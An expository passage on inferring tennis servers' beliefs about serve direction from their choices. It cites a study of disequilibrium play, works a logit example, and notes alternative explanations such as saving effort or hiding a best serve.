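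Professional tennis is useful for studying beliefs because the reward is easier to guess. In *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2025) analysed whether servers aimed to the receiver's left, right or body. If both players were using equilibrium strategies, every way of choosing directions would give the server the same chance of winning the game. They rejected this prediction, then used dynamic programming to find each server's best strategy against the receiver's observed play. Most elite servers could have won significantly more often, provided that receivers did not adapt.

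In Rawat and Rust's account, the state is the score, and the server earns 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. Because the reward is known, a researcher can use the server's choices to infer how he believes each serve direction affects his chances, provided that the researcher restricts the form those beliefs can take.

Suppose the next point decides the game and the server can aim only left or right. He aims left 60% of the time, and $\sigma=0.1$. The logit formula implies that he thinks aiming left adds $0.1\times\log(0.6/0.4)$, or about four percentage points, to his chance of winning. If aiming left really reduces his chance by four points, he is mistaken by eight. An analyst who assumed that he knew the true odds would conclude that he enjoys serving to the left enough to give up eight percentage points for it.

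Anderson and colleagues attribute the poor choices to distorted beliefs, which is more plausible than a widespread preference for losing serves. Still, the conclusion depends on the assumed reward. A server may want to save his shoulder for a long match, or hide his best serve until a more important game. Showing players their true success rates for each direction would help test the explanation, since only those who had misjudged the odds should then change where they serve.
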